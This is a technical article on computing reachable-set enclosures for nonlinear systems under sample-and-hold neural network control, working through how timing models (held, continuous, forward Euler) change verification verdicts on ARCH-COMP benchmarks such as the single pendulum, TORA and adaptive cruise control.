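# Computing reachable sets for nonlinear systems controlled by sampled neural networks

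## The sampled control loop and what it means to enclose its reachable states

Reachability analysis computes every state that a system can enter from a given set of starting states. Engineers use it to prove safety. For example, if no state that a car can reach in the next five seconds is a collision, the car is safe for that time, wherever in the starting set it began. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) cites work on the method from as early as 1971, long before anyone applied it to neural networks.

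Neural networks can now control vehicles, robots, aircraft collision avoidance systems and the heating of buildings, among other examples listed in *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023). Engineers train these controllers by trial and error against a score, or by having them imitate an existing controller. The controllers often do well in tests, but a tiny change in the input of a well-trained network can produce a badly wrong output. *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang, Tran and colleagues, 2020) gives this as a reason why network controllers have stayed out of applications with high safety requirements. Checking the network alone does not show whether the controlled system is safe, because the network's output changes the state of the physical system, which determines the next input, and a small deviation can grow or die out as this loop repeats.

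### The closed loop

The plant is the physical system under control. A differential equation describes it:

x' = f(x, u)

Here x is the state, a list of numbers such as positions, speeds and angles; u is the control input, such as a force or an acceleration; and x' is the rate at which the state changes. In nonlinear plants f contains terms such as products and sines, and the equation usually has no solution that can be written as a formula. *ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019) requires f to be Lipschitz continuous in x, which means that a change in the state alters f by at most a fixed multiple of that change. This guarantees that each starting state leads to exactly one trajectory.

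The controller is a feedforward neural network N, which passes its input through layers of neurons in one direction and has no memory. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to the result. Common activation functions are the ReLU, which is max(0, y), and the smooth, S-shaped tanh and sigmoid. The weights and constants are fixed after training, so N always gives the same output for the same state. Many controllers also rescale the network's output before it reaches the plant, and here N includes any such step.

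The network does not act all the time. It reads the state at the instants 0, h, 2h and so on, where h is the control period, and its output stays constant until the next reading. This is sample-and-hold, or zero-order hold. Xiang and colleagues give the practical reason: evaluating a network takes time, so a digital controller can only deliver new values at intervals. The closed loop is then

x'(t) = f(x(t), N(x(kh)))  for kh ≤ t < (k+1)h,  k = 0, 1, 2, …

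The state appears twice in this equation, as x(t), which changes continuously, and as x(kh), which stays fixed at the last reading. The plant runs without correction until the next sample, when the network responds to the state it has reached. Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021), in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, make the usual assumption that the new output is available at the instant of the reading, although any real processor takes some time to compute it.

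### Sample instants and the time between them

Let X0 be the set of starting states. The reachable set at time t, written R(t), contains the states x(t) of all trajectories that start in X0. The reachable set over a time interval is the union of R(t) for all t in the interval. Tools enclose this union in a flowpipe, which is a sequence of sets that each contain the reachable states over a short subinterval. Together, the subintervals cover the whole interval.

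A flowpipe also covers the states between samples, which the sets R(0), R(h), R(2h) leave out. For example, suppose a cart on a straight track has position p and velocity v, and its control input is its acceleration, so p' = v and v' = u. The controller is u = −2v with a control period of one second, and the cart starts at p = 0 with v = 1. The controller applies u = −2 for the first second, so v(t) = 1 − 2t and p(t) = t − t². At t = 1 the cart is back at p = 0 with v = −1, so the controller applies u = +2 and the cart makes the same motion in the opposite direction. The cart is therefore at p = 0 at every sample but 0.25 away halfway through each period, so it violates the requirement "stay within 0.1 of the origin" in every period, even though it meets the requirement at every sample.

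Published specifications come in both continuous-time and discrete-time forms. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), from a yearly competition for verification tools, describes a model airplane whose sideways position and three orientation angles must stay between −1 and 1. The continuous-time version requires this at every instant for two seconds, while the discrete-time version requires it at only 21 instants, so proving the discrete-time version does not prove the continuous-time one.

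### The exact question has no general algorithm

Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, proved that no program can correctly decide, for every plant, network, starting set and set of bad states, whether the loop can reach a bad state. This holds even for a discrete-time plant that only copies the control input into the state, with a single starting state.

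The proof uses the control loop to simulate a two-counter machine, a simple computer with two counters that hold whole numbers and a program of numbered lines. A line can add one to a counter, subtract one from it (zero stays zero), jump to another line if a counter is zero, or stop. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it ever stops. Schilling and Zimmermann turn any program of this kind into a ReLU network that takes the current line number and the two counter values as its three inputs and outputs their values one step later.

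The construction uses a group of neurons for each line. The first part of each group outputs 1 if the current line number n equals the group's line number j, and 0 otherwise. For whole numbers, max(0, 1 − max(0, n − j) − max(0, j − n)) computes this using only ReLUs and sums. The second part carries out the instruction if it receives 1, and passes all three numbers on unchanged if it receives 0. The groups run in parallel, and the output layer adds their results. In a program of k lines, the last of which is the stop line, k − 1 groups contribute to the sum. One outputs the new values and the other k − 2 output the old ones, so the output layer subtracts k − 2 copies of the old values, leaving only the new ones. On the stop line, every group passes its input on, so the subtraction leaves one copy and the state no longer changes.

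The plant returns the result as the next state, so each round of the control loop performs one step of the machine. Starting from (0, 0, 0), the loop reaches a state containing the stop instruction's line number exactly when the program stops. A general algorithm for reachability could therefore decide whether any given program stops, which is impossible. Six hidden layers with integer weights are enough for this construction, and one hidden layer is enough if the network can have more inputs and outputs.

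The theorem concerns unlimited time. With this trivial plant and one starting state, running the loop for a thousand steps settles what happens in them. Schilling and Zimmermann also describe a class of plants, including ones that switch between linear maps, for which a search through 0, 1, 2, … steps will find a reachable bad state if there is one but may run forever if there is none. For nonlinear differential equations, as Schilling and colleagues point out, even membership of a state in R(t) is undecidable, and this is already true of the plant without a network. The tools therefore fix a time horizon and give up exactness.

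### Enclosures and verdicts

An enclosure is a computed set that is guaranteed to contain every reachable state and may contain others. A method is sound if its enclosures never miss a reachable state of the model it analyses. If a sound method's enclosure contains no bad state, the model cannot reach one, however loose the enclosure is. If the enclosure does contain bad states, the model may still be unable to reach any of them.

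To prove that every trajectory reaches a goal region, it is enough to show that the whole enclosure for some instant or time interval lies inside that region. The proof fails if any part of that enclosure lies outside the goal, even a part that no trajectory enters.

A tool can therefore return three verdicts. *Verified* means it has proved the property for all starting states. *Falsified* means it has found an actual trajectory that breaks the property. *Unknown* means the enclosure was too loose for a proof and the search for a counterexample found nothing. A controller with an unknown verdict may still be safe.

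Simulation can help to falsify a safety property but cannot verify it. The competition's airplane starts with six uncertain quantities, each between 0 and 1. A grid with 100 values for each quantity requires 10¹² simulations and leaves gaps between neighbouring starting points in which a trajectory could become unsafe. Each simulation also has numerical error. For this reason, the developers of the tool CORA check a violating simulation by running the set-based analysis from its starting point and confirming that the resulting thin enclosure leaves the safe set. This check confirms a violation for the airplane controller. JuliaReach, another tool, starts from the highest value of each coordinate and finds a violation within seven control periods, in about two seconds of computing time.

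### The computation that nearly all tools share

Huang and colleagues, Xiang and colleagues, Wang and colleagues and Schilling and colleagues all publish versions of the same procedure.

1. Begin with a set X that contains all starting states.
2. Compute a set U that contains the network's output for every state in X.
3. Enclose the plant's motion for one control period, for every start in X and every constant input in U. Add the result to the flowpipe.
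4. Take the enclosure at the end of the period as the new X and go back to step 2.

Soundness follows by induction. If X contains every state the system can be in at the sample, then U contains every output the network can give. Step 3 therefore covers every possible motion, and the new X again contains every possible state.

In step 3, many tools add u to the state as an extra variable with u' = 0. A standard solver for differential equations can then handle the held input without modeling the network that produced it. Schilling and colleagues do this, as does the method in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026), which alternates between bounding the network and computing flowpipes for the plant.

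The scheme is appealing because researchers had already built good solvers for enclosing the solutions of differential equations and, separately, good tools for bounding the outputs of networks. The loop only has to pass sets from one to the other. Wang and colleagues classify the tools by what they pass. Some compute only the range of the reachable states. Others compute a function from the starting state to the later state, with an error bound, which preserves how the later state depends on the starting state. The functions usually give tighter flowpipes but take more computation.

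A minority of tools handle several periods as one problem. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) calls these tools combinatorial because they write the plant and the network together as one optimisation problem with continuous and yes-or-no variables. According to the paper, they do not scale to large networks, while step-by-step tools lose too much precision. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction between "concrete" analysis, which puts a fresh box around the states after each step, and "symbolic" analysis, which covers several steps at once. Repeated boxing can quickly make the enclosure very coarse, even in one dimension.

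### An example in full

Take the plant x' = u with the controller u = −x(kh). The state is a single number, and the controller always pushes it towards zero. Let h = 0.5 and let the starting set be [−1, 1].

During a period the input stays at −x(kh), so after a time t within the period the state is x(kh) − t·x(kh) = (1 − t)·x(kh). At the end of the period, when t = 0.5, the state is half of x(kh). The true reachable set therefore halves in width each period, from [−1, 1] to [−0.5, 0.5] and then to [−0.25, 0.25]. After ten periods its half-width is 1/1024, about 0.001.

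We now apply the shared procedure with intervals as the sets. The network's output over [−1, 1] fills the interval [−1, 1]. The plant adds 0.5u to x, and with x and u each anywhere in [−1, 1], the sum lies in [−1.5, 1.5]. The next period gives [−2.25, 2.25], and each further period multiplies the half-width by 1.5. After ten periods the half-width is about 58.

Both computed ranges were exact for their input intervals. The network's output over [−1, 1] is [−1, 1], and the plant's motion from those two intervals fills [−1.5, 1.5], so a better network analyser or equation solver would not reduce the error. The whole error arises because the pair of intervals does not record which input belongs to which state. It therefore includes x = 1, u = 1, where the state is at the right-hand end and the input pushes it further right, although the controller produces u = 1 only at x = −1. Because the calculation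 must allow for such combinations, the enclosure grows without limit even though the system is stable. It is still sound, since [−58, 58] contains [−0.001, 0.001], but it could prove almost nothing.

Faster sampling makes the half-widths larger, even though the state moves less in each period. Over the same five seconds, the half-widths are as follows.

| Control period h | Periods in 5 s | True half-width | x and u treated as independent |
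|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.001 | 58 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 0.003 | 87 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 0.006 | 132 |
| towards 0 | without limit | 0.007 | 148 |

Each period now multiplies the half-width by only 1 + h, but there are 5/h periods, so the total growth factor (1 + h)^(5/h) rises towards e⁵ as h shrinks.

We can recover the exact answer in this example by keeping track of how the input depends on the state. We can write the starting state as x = s, where s is an unknown number between −1 and 1, and the input as u = −s, using the same s. After one period the state is s − 0.5s = 0.5s. Much of the research on these systems aims to preserve this link when the controller is a real network and the plant is nonlinear, so that no short formula connects u to x. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) uses shared symbols much like s to preserve the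 linear part of the link, and limits their number to keep the computation manageable. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) compares bounds that handle the plant's own effect and the network's effect separately with bounds that first add the two effects, so that opposing effects can cancel.

The example is extreme because the plant's motion depends entirely on the controller, but the same thing happened in practice. Wang and colleagues report that early methods that combined interval bounds on the network with a solver for the plant gave very large errors, mainly because they neglected the interaction between controller and plant.

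### Where the errors come from

Five sources of error recur in the systems that follow.

- **A wrong timing model.** The analysis may describe a loop that acts at other times than the real one, for instance one with continuous feedback, in which the output follows the state at every instant, or one that replaces the differential equation by forward Euler steps, as Akinwande and colleagues do. The enclosure can then be tight and sound for that model and still miss states of the sampled system.
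- **Plant integration.** The solver replaces the unknown solution of the differential equation by something simpler, often a polynomial, and must add a remainder that bounds the difference.
- **Network approximation.** Exact output sets of networks are expensive to compute, so tools enclose the output between simpler functions, and the gap between these widens with the input set.
- **Dependency loss at the sample.** The link between state and control input disappears when sets pass from one half of the computation to the other, as in the example above.
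- **The wrapping effect.** A set that rotates or bends needs a slightly larger cover each time a tool puts a simple shape around it, and the next step starts from the cover.

### The ARCH-COMP competition

Most of the systems in the coming sections are benchmarks from ARCH-COMP, a yearly "friendly competition" at the workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems. Its category for neural network controllers ran for the eighth time in 2026. ARCH-COMP tests tools on closed loops, while a sister competition, VNN-COMP, tests them on networks alone. Sasaki and colleagues state that the aim is to survey existing tools, not to rank the results. They add that the choice of benchmarks involved compromises that may favor some tools.

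The 2026 edition had 12 benchmarks, the same as in 2025, and some of them come with several controllers or specifications. The networks are small by current standards, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Four tools took part, and all of them ran on the same server, with a 64-core processor and 995 GB of memory. This makes computing times easier to compare, though the tools' programming languages still affect them.

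| Tool | Developers | Network | Plant | Verified / falsified / unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | Technical University of Munich | polynomial zonotopes (sets that can curve) | set-based reachability methods | 14 / 7 / 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | linear bounds | Taylor models (polynomials with an error interval) | 14 / 7 / 1 |
| immrax | Georgia Institute of Technology | linear bounds | intervals and polytopes | 4 / 2 / 0 |
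| JuliaReach | researchers in Mexico, Uruguay and Denmark | zonotopes (centrally symmetric polytopes) | Taylor models | 11 / 4 / 2 |

The last column counts the entries in each tool's own results table. These tables do not all cover the same instances, so the totals cannot be used to rank the tools. CORA's count also includes a cart-pole proof from a smaller starting set than the benchmark prescribes, and the table for immrax marks an attitude control problem as falsified, although immrax's developers write in the accompanying text that they verified it. The developers tuned their own tools' settings, so the results show how each tool performs when an expert configures it.

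In the benchmarks with differential equations, three of the tools analyse the sampled loop. At present immrax supports only continuous feedback, and its developers interpret every benchmark that way. If its verdict differs from another tool's, both can therefore be correct for the systems they analysed.

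## Single pendulum: one network, three models of when it acts, and different verdicts

The single pendulum is one of the smallest benchmarks in the competition, with only two state variables. The same network passes or fails depending on when we assume it acts.

### The benchmark and its verdicts

A ball of mass m sits on a massless rod of length L, and the network sets the torque T at the pivot. Sasaki and colleagues give the equation of motion:

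θ'' = (g/L) sin θ + (T − cθ') / (mL²)

Here θ is the angle from the upright position, g is gravity and c is friction. Gravity pulls the ball away from upright. With m = L = 0.5, g = 1 and c = 0, and with v for the angular velocity and u for the torque, the equation becomes

θ' = v,  v' = 2 sin θ + 8u

The network has two hidden layers of 25 ReLU neurons, was trained to imitate an existing controller, and acts every h = 0.05 seconds. The pendulum starts with θ between 1 and 1.175 radians and v between 0 and 0.2 radians per second. From 0.5 to 1 second, θ must lie between 0 and 1. In almost every starting state, θ is above this range, and in most it is increasing. The network has ten control periods to bring θ into the range.

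CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach analyse the loop with sample-and-hold, and all three verify it in 0.6 to 4.1 seconds of computing time. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) states that NNV also verified it a year earlier, after cutting the starting set into 35 × 40 pieces. The developers of immrax, who assume continuous feedback, report that it fails, because their simulation from the upper corner of the starting set (θ = 1.175, v = 0.2) has not entered the permitted range after 0.5 seconds.

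Akinwande and colleagues use a third model, in which they discretize the plant with forward Euler steps, following the competition's rule for discrete-time versions. They run six tools on this model, including their own, CLIPPER. They list the pendulum's specification as violated because a sampled trajectory was outside the permitted range at one of the required steps.

The table adds three other benchmark instances that come up below.

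| Benchmark | Sample-and-hold (CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach) | Continuous feedback (immrax) | Forward Euler (Akinwande and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | verified | falsified | does not hold |
| TORA, sigmoid network | verified | verified | does not hold |
| TORA, tanh network | verified | verified | does not hold |
| Attitude control | verified | reports conflict | verified |

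### What forward Euler does to the pendulum

Forward Euler takes the rate of change at the start of a step and applies it to the whole step. For the pendulum this means θ(k+1) = θ(k) + h·v(k), so the new angle depends on the old velocity. If the torque slows or reverses the pendulum during a step, the change in velocity affects the computed angle only one step later.

We can calculate the size of this error for a constant acceleration a. The velocity at step k is v(0) + kha, and adding up n steps gives

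Euler: θ(0) + nh·v(0) + a h² n(n − 1)/2
Exact: θ(0) + nh·v(0) + a h² n²/2

Euler's angle differs from the exact one by −a n h²/2. When a is negative, Euler's angle is too large.

From the upper corner, the pendulum would reach 1.175 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.275 radians in half a second without acceleration. To be at 1 by then, it needs a constant acceleration a with 0.125a = −0.275, so a = −2.2. With n = 10, Euler's method overestimates the resulting angle by 2.2 × 10 × 0.0025/2, or about 0.03 radians, so the Euler model needs a = −2.44 to reach 1 in time. A controller that supplies an acceleration between −2.2 and −2.44 therefore meets the requirement on the real plant but fails it in the Euler model. The real network's acceleration varies, but an error of this size is enough to change the verdict if the margin is small.

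The error can also hide a violation. Suppose a system starts at rest at position 0, accelerates at a = 1, and must stay below 0.12 for half a second. Ten Euler steps give a final position of 0.1125, which is within the limit, but the true final position is 0.125, which exceeds it.

### TORA: two more verdicts that change

TORA is a cart on a spring with a rotating weight inside it. The cart's position x₁ and velocity x₂ follow x₁' = x₂ and x₂' = −x₁ + 0.1 sin x₃, where x₃ is the angle of the weight's arm. The network controls the arm. Two of the benchmark's three networks act every 0.5 seconds and must bring the cart from about (x₁, x₂) = (−0.76, −0.44) into the region with x₁ between −0.1 and 0.2 and x₂ between −0.9 and −0.6 within five seconds. All four competition tools verify both instances, immrax with continuous feedback and the others with the hold. Akinwande and colleagues list both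 as failing under Euler, but cautiously, since they hold that a sampled trajectory that misses the goal at every step only "suggests" a failure.

No trajectory of the Euler model can enter the goal region, whatever the network does. Let r = √(x₁² + x₂²). Without the arm, the cart and spring would oscillate with constant r, but an Euler step would multiply r by √(1 + h²), which is 1.118 for h = 0.5. The starting states have r of at least 0.864, and r is at most 0.922 in the goal region. After one Euler step, r is at least 0.94, even if the arm's small force acts directly against the growth. In every later step, the arm can reduce r by at most 0.05, which is less than the growth, so r keeps rising.

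We therefore can't learn anything about the networks from the Euler verdicts on these two instances. The two papers also give different output scalings for the sigmoid network, but this does not affect the verdicts. The competition report uses 11·f(x) for both networks, while the appendix of Akinwande and colleagues gives 22·f(x) − 11 for the sigmoid one.

The third TORA network raises a problem with the appendix itself. This network acts once per second and must keep all four state components between −2 and 2 for 20 steps. Akinwande and colleagues treat the specification as true under Euler, and five tools certify it in their comparison. But with the step of one second given in the appendix, three Euler steps lead to

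x₁(3) = 2(x₂(0) − x₁(0)) + 0.2 sin x₃(0) + 0.1 sin x₃(1)

The benchmark's starting set has x₁ between 0.6 and 0.7 and x₂ between −0.7 and −0.6, so x₁(3) is below −2.4 for every starting point. The network cannot prevent this, since its output has not yet had time to affect x₁. Either the experiments used a different model from the one in the appendix, or all five certificates are wrong. A different model is more likely, since five different tools gave the same result. This is a reason for some caution about the pendulum entry too, although the error estimate above makes that verdict plausible.

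### Declaring the map to be the system

Researchers who work with discrete-time models usually defend them by defining the system as the discrete-time map itself. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) does this explicitly. Its certificates apply to a map Φ that advances the plant by one step of a fixed numerical formula, with the network evaluated exactly. Xie and Alanwar point out that this is standard practice in discrete-time reachability, that the benchmark models in that field are typically discretised continuous plants, and that Φ is what a simulator executes.

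Leaving out the discretisation error is consistent, and it suits a comparison of two polynomial approximation methods because it favours neither. The results are less useful for a physical pendulum, since a certificate for Φ covers the plant only if someone also bounds the difference between Φ and the plant.

Xie and Alanwar describe what such a bound requires. For each step, one computes a set that contains the difference between the true motion over time h and Φ for every state in the current enclosure. Adding this set to the enclosure extends the certificate to the continuous plant at the sample instants. Covering the times in between also requires an enclosure of the motion within each step. Solvers that integrate differential equations with guaranteed error bounds already provide both.

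Xie and Alanwar use the classical fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, which evaluates f four times per step and has an error per step of order h⁵, compared with h² for Euler's method.

For the pendulum, the true angle after one step minus Euler's is h²/2 times a weighted average of the acceleration over the step. If the acceleration in the current enclosure lies between −3 and −1, the difference lies between −0.00375 and −0.00125. Adding that interval widens the enclosure by 0.0025 and shifts its centre down by 0.0025, towards the true states. A bound on only the size of the error, ±0.00375, would widen the enclosure by three times as much and leave its centre uncorrected, which matters because the margin at 0.5 seconds is so small.

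### The age of the sample

Continuous feedback has no discretisation error, but it leaves out the real loop's delay. At time t, the held input N(x(kh)) responds to a state that is t − kh seconds old. This age rises from 0 to h during each period and averages h/2. For small h, the held loop therefore behaves much like a continuous loop with a sensor delay of h/2, here 0.025 seconds.

The delay from holding the control input between samples can help here, although delay usually makes control worse. As the pendulum swings back towards upright, its angle shrinks and its speed grows, and a typical controller responds by easing off. With the hold, it eases off slightly late, so it pushes harder for longer and the pendulum reaches upright sooner.

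We can measure the effect using a simple stand-in for the network. Suppose gravity and torque together produce the acceleration −2.2θ − 2v, and the held version keeps this value constant for each 0.05-second period. With these two gains, the margin at 0.5 seconds is small. Starting from the upper corner, the three models give the following angles.

| Model | Angle at 0.5 s | θ ≤ 1? |
|---|---|---|
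| Sample-and-hold, exact motion | 0.994 | yes |
| Continuous feedback | 1.005 | no |
| Forward Euler, h = 0.05 | 1.016 | no |

The verdicts follow the same pattern as in the benchmark. The continuous loop reaches the permitted range only about seven milliseconds late. Because the stand-in is a different network, this does not prove that the same thing happens in the benchmark, but it shows that differences of one or two hundredths of a radian are enough to produce this pattern.

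If h shrinks and the controller acts at every step, the Euler result approaches 1.005, the value for continuous feedback. Approaching 0.994, the value for the held loop, requires integrating the plant in many small steps while keeping the input fixed for the full 0.05 seconds.

### A bound on the gap between the two loops

A continuous-feedback enclosure can still support a proof about the held loop if we know how far apart the two loops can drift. Let x(t) be a trajectory of the held loop and y(t) the trajectory of the continuous loop from the same start. Four constants are needed, all valid on a region that contains both trajectories:

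- L_u bounds how strongly the plant responds to the input: changing u by some amount changes f(x, u) by at most L_u times that amount.
- K does the same for the network: changing the state changes N by at most K times as much.
- M is the highest speed |f(x, u)| at which the held loop's state moves.
- L bounds how fast the continuous closed loop can pull two states apart: f(x, N(x)) and f(y, N(y)) differ by at most L·|x − y|.

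The rates of change of the two trajectories differ by

|x' − y'| ≤ |f(x, N(x(kh))) − f(x, N(x))| + |f(x, N(x)) − f(y, N(y))|

The first term comes from the age of the sample. Since its last reading the state has moved by at most Mh, so the network's output is out of date by at most KMh, and this changes f by at most L_u K M h. The second term is at most L·|x − y|. The gap d(t) = |x(t) − y(t)| therefore starts at 0 and grows at a rate of at most L·d + L_u K M h. Gronwall's inequality, a standard result that turns a bound on a growth rate into a bound on the quantity itself, gives

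d(t) ≤ (L_u K M h / L) · (e^(Lt) − 1)

Widening the continuous-feedback enclosure at time t by this bound in every direction gives a set that contains every state of the held loop at time t. One must choose the region for the constants in advance, then check that the widened sets stay inside it.

The drawback of this bound is that it grows exponentially with time. For the stand-in, with Euclidean distances, L_u = 1, K is about 2.97, M about 2.99 and L about 3.05. At 0.5 seconds the bound is 0.52, while the angles in the table differ by only 0.01. At one second it is 2.9, though the permitted range is only 1 radian wide. To bring the bound at 0.5 seconds down to 0.01, the controller would have to act about once per millisecond.

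Much of the excess arises because a bound based on L grows even when the controller is pulling the trajectories together. One can replace L with a matrix measure, a growth rate that is negative when neighbouring trajectories converge. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) uses such rates to bound how fast computed intervals widen. For the stand-in, replacing L lowers the bound at 0.5 seconds from 0.52 to 0.23, which is still far too large for the pendulum. The bound is more useful when the continuous loop passes with a wide margin, the sampling is fast and the horizon is short.

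### How immrax encloses the continuous loop

With continuous feedback, the closed loop is y' = f(y, N(y)), an ordinary differential equation with no memory of earlier samples. The interval method behind immrax relies on this. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, build the method in these steps.

1. **Bound the network by linear functions.** An existing algorithm called CROWN finds the range of inputs each neuron can receive when the state lies in a given box. It places one straight line below the neuron's activation function on that range and one above it, and combines these lines through the layers. The result is a pair of linear functions with C₁x + d₁ ≤ N(x) ≤ C₂x + d₂ everywhere in the box.
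2. **Turn them into an inclusion function.** An inclusion function takes the two ends of a box and returns a lower and an upper bound on N inside it. For the lower bound, one inserts the lower end of each coordinate that has a positive coefficient in C₁ and the upper end of each coordinate that has a negative one. The upper bound works the other way round.
3. **Bound the plant.** A similar function, the decomposition function, bounds each component of f from below and above, given a box of states and an interval of inputs.
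4. **Build the embedding system.** The lower and upper ends of the box become the state of a new differential equation with twice as many variables. The lower end of coordinate i moves at a rate no higher than any rate x_i' can take on the face of the box where x_i is at its lower end. The upper end moves at a rate no lower than any on the opposite face.
5. **Follow one trajectory.** Start the new system at the ends of the starting box. At every later time, its state gives the two corners of a box that contains all reachable states.

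The method is sound because a trajectory can leave the box only through a face, and each face moves outwards at least as fast as any trajectory on it. The pendulum's embedding system has four variables.

Bounding the network's output on each face separately, rather than over the whole box, can give a much smaller box. Consider the earlier example x' = u with u = −x, but with continuous feedback and the starting set [−1, 1]. On the lower face of the box [−r, r], the network's output is exactly r, so the face moves inwards and r' = −r. After five seconds r = e⁻⁵, about 0.007, which is the exact answer. A bound over the whole box allows outputs as low as −r, so the face moves outwards with r' = r, and after five seconds r = e⁵, about 148.

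Jafarpour and colleagues define three versions along these lines. The global version bounds the network over the whole box. The hybrid version computes the linear functions once for the whole box but evaluates them on each face, and the local version runs CROWN again for individual faces. For ReLU networks, they prove that the local version's box lies inside the hybrid version's, which lies inside the global version's. For a state with n components, the local version needs n runs of CROWN per integration step, while the others need one.

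### What dropping the hold gains

When the input is held between samples, a state now on the lower face may have been anywhere in the box at the last sample, so the input it receives may differ from the network's output on that face. Harapanahalli and colleagues, from the same research group, analyse this held loop with interval methods, so these methods do not require continuous feedback. Their general scheme is the shared step-by-step procedure with boxes as the sets, which gave the half-width of 58 in the example x' = u.

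They also describe a sharper version that evaluates the network's bounds on each face as it was when the sample was taken. In the example, this gives the exact answer for periods shorter than one second. But it relies on trajectories keeping their order during the period. With h = 1.5, the state that starts at −1 ends at 0.5 and the one that starts at 1 ends at −0.5, so their order reverses.

Continuous feedback avoids these difficulties and makes the calculation very fast. On the competition server, immrax took 0.03 seconds for the pendulum and 0.04 seconds for each of the two TORA networks with a goal region. CORA took 2.4 and 4.7 seconds on those two networks. JuliaReach kept the hold and still took less than 0.15 seconds on each, so a fast calculation does not always require dropping it. Engineers can also differentiate through immrax's whole calculation, which lets them train a network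 for a tight enclosure.

### The polytope version

Boxes fit poorly when the state's components are linked, as angle and velocity are in a swinging pendulum. For the pendulum, TORA and attitude control, immrax's developers used a newer method from *Parametric Reachable Sets Via Controlled Dynamical Embeddings* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2025). The method encloses the states in a polytope, a region with flat faces, and each face can turn as the system moves.

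Let c(t) be one trajectory of the system, which serves as the centre. Face k has a direction α_k, written as a row of numbers, and an offset y_k, and the polytope contains the states with

α_k (x − c) ≤ y_k for every k

For a linear system x' = Ax, turning the faces according to α_k' = −α_k A eliminates the wrapping effect. The rate of change of α_k(x − c) is then −α_k A(x − c) + α_k A(x − c) = 0, so this quantity stays constant along every trajectory and the offsets never have to grow.

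For a nonlinear system, A becomes the linearisation of the system along the centre trajectory, meaning its best linear approximation near c(t). The cancellation is then no longer exact, and the offset has to absorb what is left:

y_k' ≥ the largest value of α_k' (x − c) + α_k (f(x) − f(c)) over all x on face k

where f now stands for the whole closed loop. The terms that are linear in x − c cancel, so for a small set the remainder is much smaller than the motion itself. Harapanahalli and Coogan prove that the faces may in fact turn in almost any continuous way, provided the offsets compensate. A poor choice of directions makes the enclosure larger but not unsound.

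To include the network, immrax runs CROWN with the same slope for the lower and upper bounds. The network then acts as a linear controller plus an error interval, and the linear part can contribute to the cancellation. A single trajectory of a larger system still gives the whole enclosure. For the pendulum, with a four-faced enclosure, that system has 14 variables: two for the centre, eight for the directions and four for the offsets.

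### The attitude-control disagreement

In the attitude-control benchmark, a network updates three torques on a rotating rigid body every 0.1 seconds. The state has six components, three for the rotation rates and three for the orientation. It must stay out of a given unsafe box for three seconds. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all verify this with the torques held constant between updates.

It is unclear whether immrax verified or falsified the pendulum benchmark. The 2026 report's table marks it as falsified, while the developers' text reports a proof. The 2025 report contains the same conflict, and its general discussion, by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, also states that immrax found counterexamples for both the pendulum and attitude control. Sasaki and colleagues again name attitude control as a benchmark where continuous feedback can change the outcome.

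The evidence favours the developers' text. A verdict of "falsified" requires an actual trajectory. Both reports describe such a trajectory and its starting point for the pendulum, but neither does for attitude control. In the Euler comparison by Akinwande and colleagues, immrax also certified this benchmark, though for a different model of the loop.

The wording of the benchmark may have caused the confusion. After stating that the system should not reach the unsafe set, Sasaki and colleagues add, "We want to show that the above specification does not hold." Someone who took "specification" to mean reaching the unsafe set would record a successful safety proof as a falsification. This explanation is a guess. Until the developers publish a counterexample or correct the table, the pendulum is the only benchmark in the competition with clear evidence that dropping the hold changes the verdict.

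## Adaptive cruise control: alternating between network output sets and plant flow

In the adaptive cruise control benchmark, a car must keep a safe distance from a car that brakes ahead of it. The safety margin is metres wide, whereas the pendulum result depended on hundredths of a radian. Even the oldest version of the procedure from the opening section, which alternates between network and plant, can therefore verify this benchmark.

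### The benchmark and its margin

The state has six components: the position x, speed v and acceleration a of the lead car, and the same three for the car behind it, called the ego car. Both cars obey

x' = v,  v' = a,  a' = −2a + 2u − 0.0001v²

where u is the commanded acceleration and the last term represents air drag. The actual acceleration follows the command with a lag of about half a second. The lead car brakes with u = −2 throughout. A network with five layers of 20 neurons sets the ego car's u every 0.1 seconds. Its inputs are the set speed of 30 m/s, the desired time gap of 1.4 seconds, the ego car's speed, the distance between the cars and their relative speed.

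The distance must be at least 10 + 1.4·v_ego metres for five seconds, or 50 control periods. Sasaki and colleagues describe the aim as checking for a collision, but the rule is much stricter than avoiding one, since it requires 52 metres at 30 m/s.

The lead car starts between 90 and 110 and the ego car between 10 and 11, so the gap is at least 79 metres. The ego car's speed is at most 30.2 m/s, so the required distance is at most 52.3 metres. That leaves a margin of at least 26.7 metres.

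We can also calculate the margin left after five seconds. Without drag, a constant command u changes a car's speed by 4.5u and its position by 10.25u in that time. Braking leaves the lead car 20.5 metres behind where it would have been at constant speed. But it starts at least 1.8 m/s faster than the ego car, which adds at least 9 metres to the gap over five seconds. If the ego car holds its speed, the margin is still at least 26.7 + 9 − 20.5 = 15.2 metres, so the ego car doesn't need to brake.

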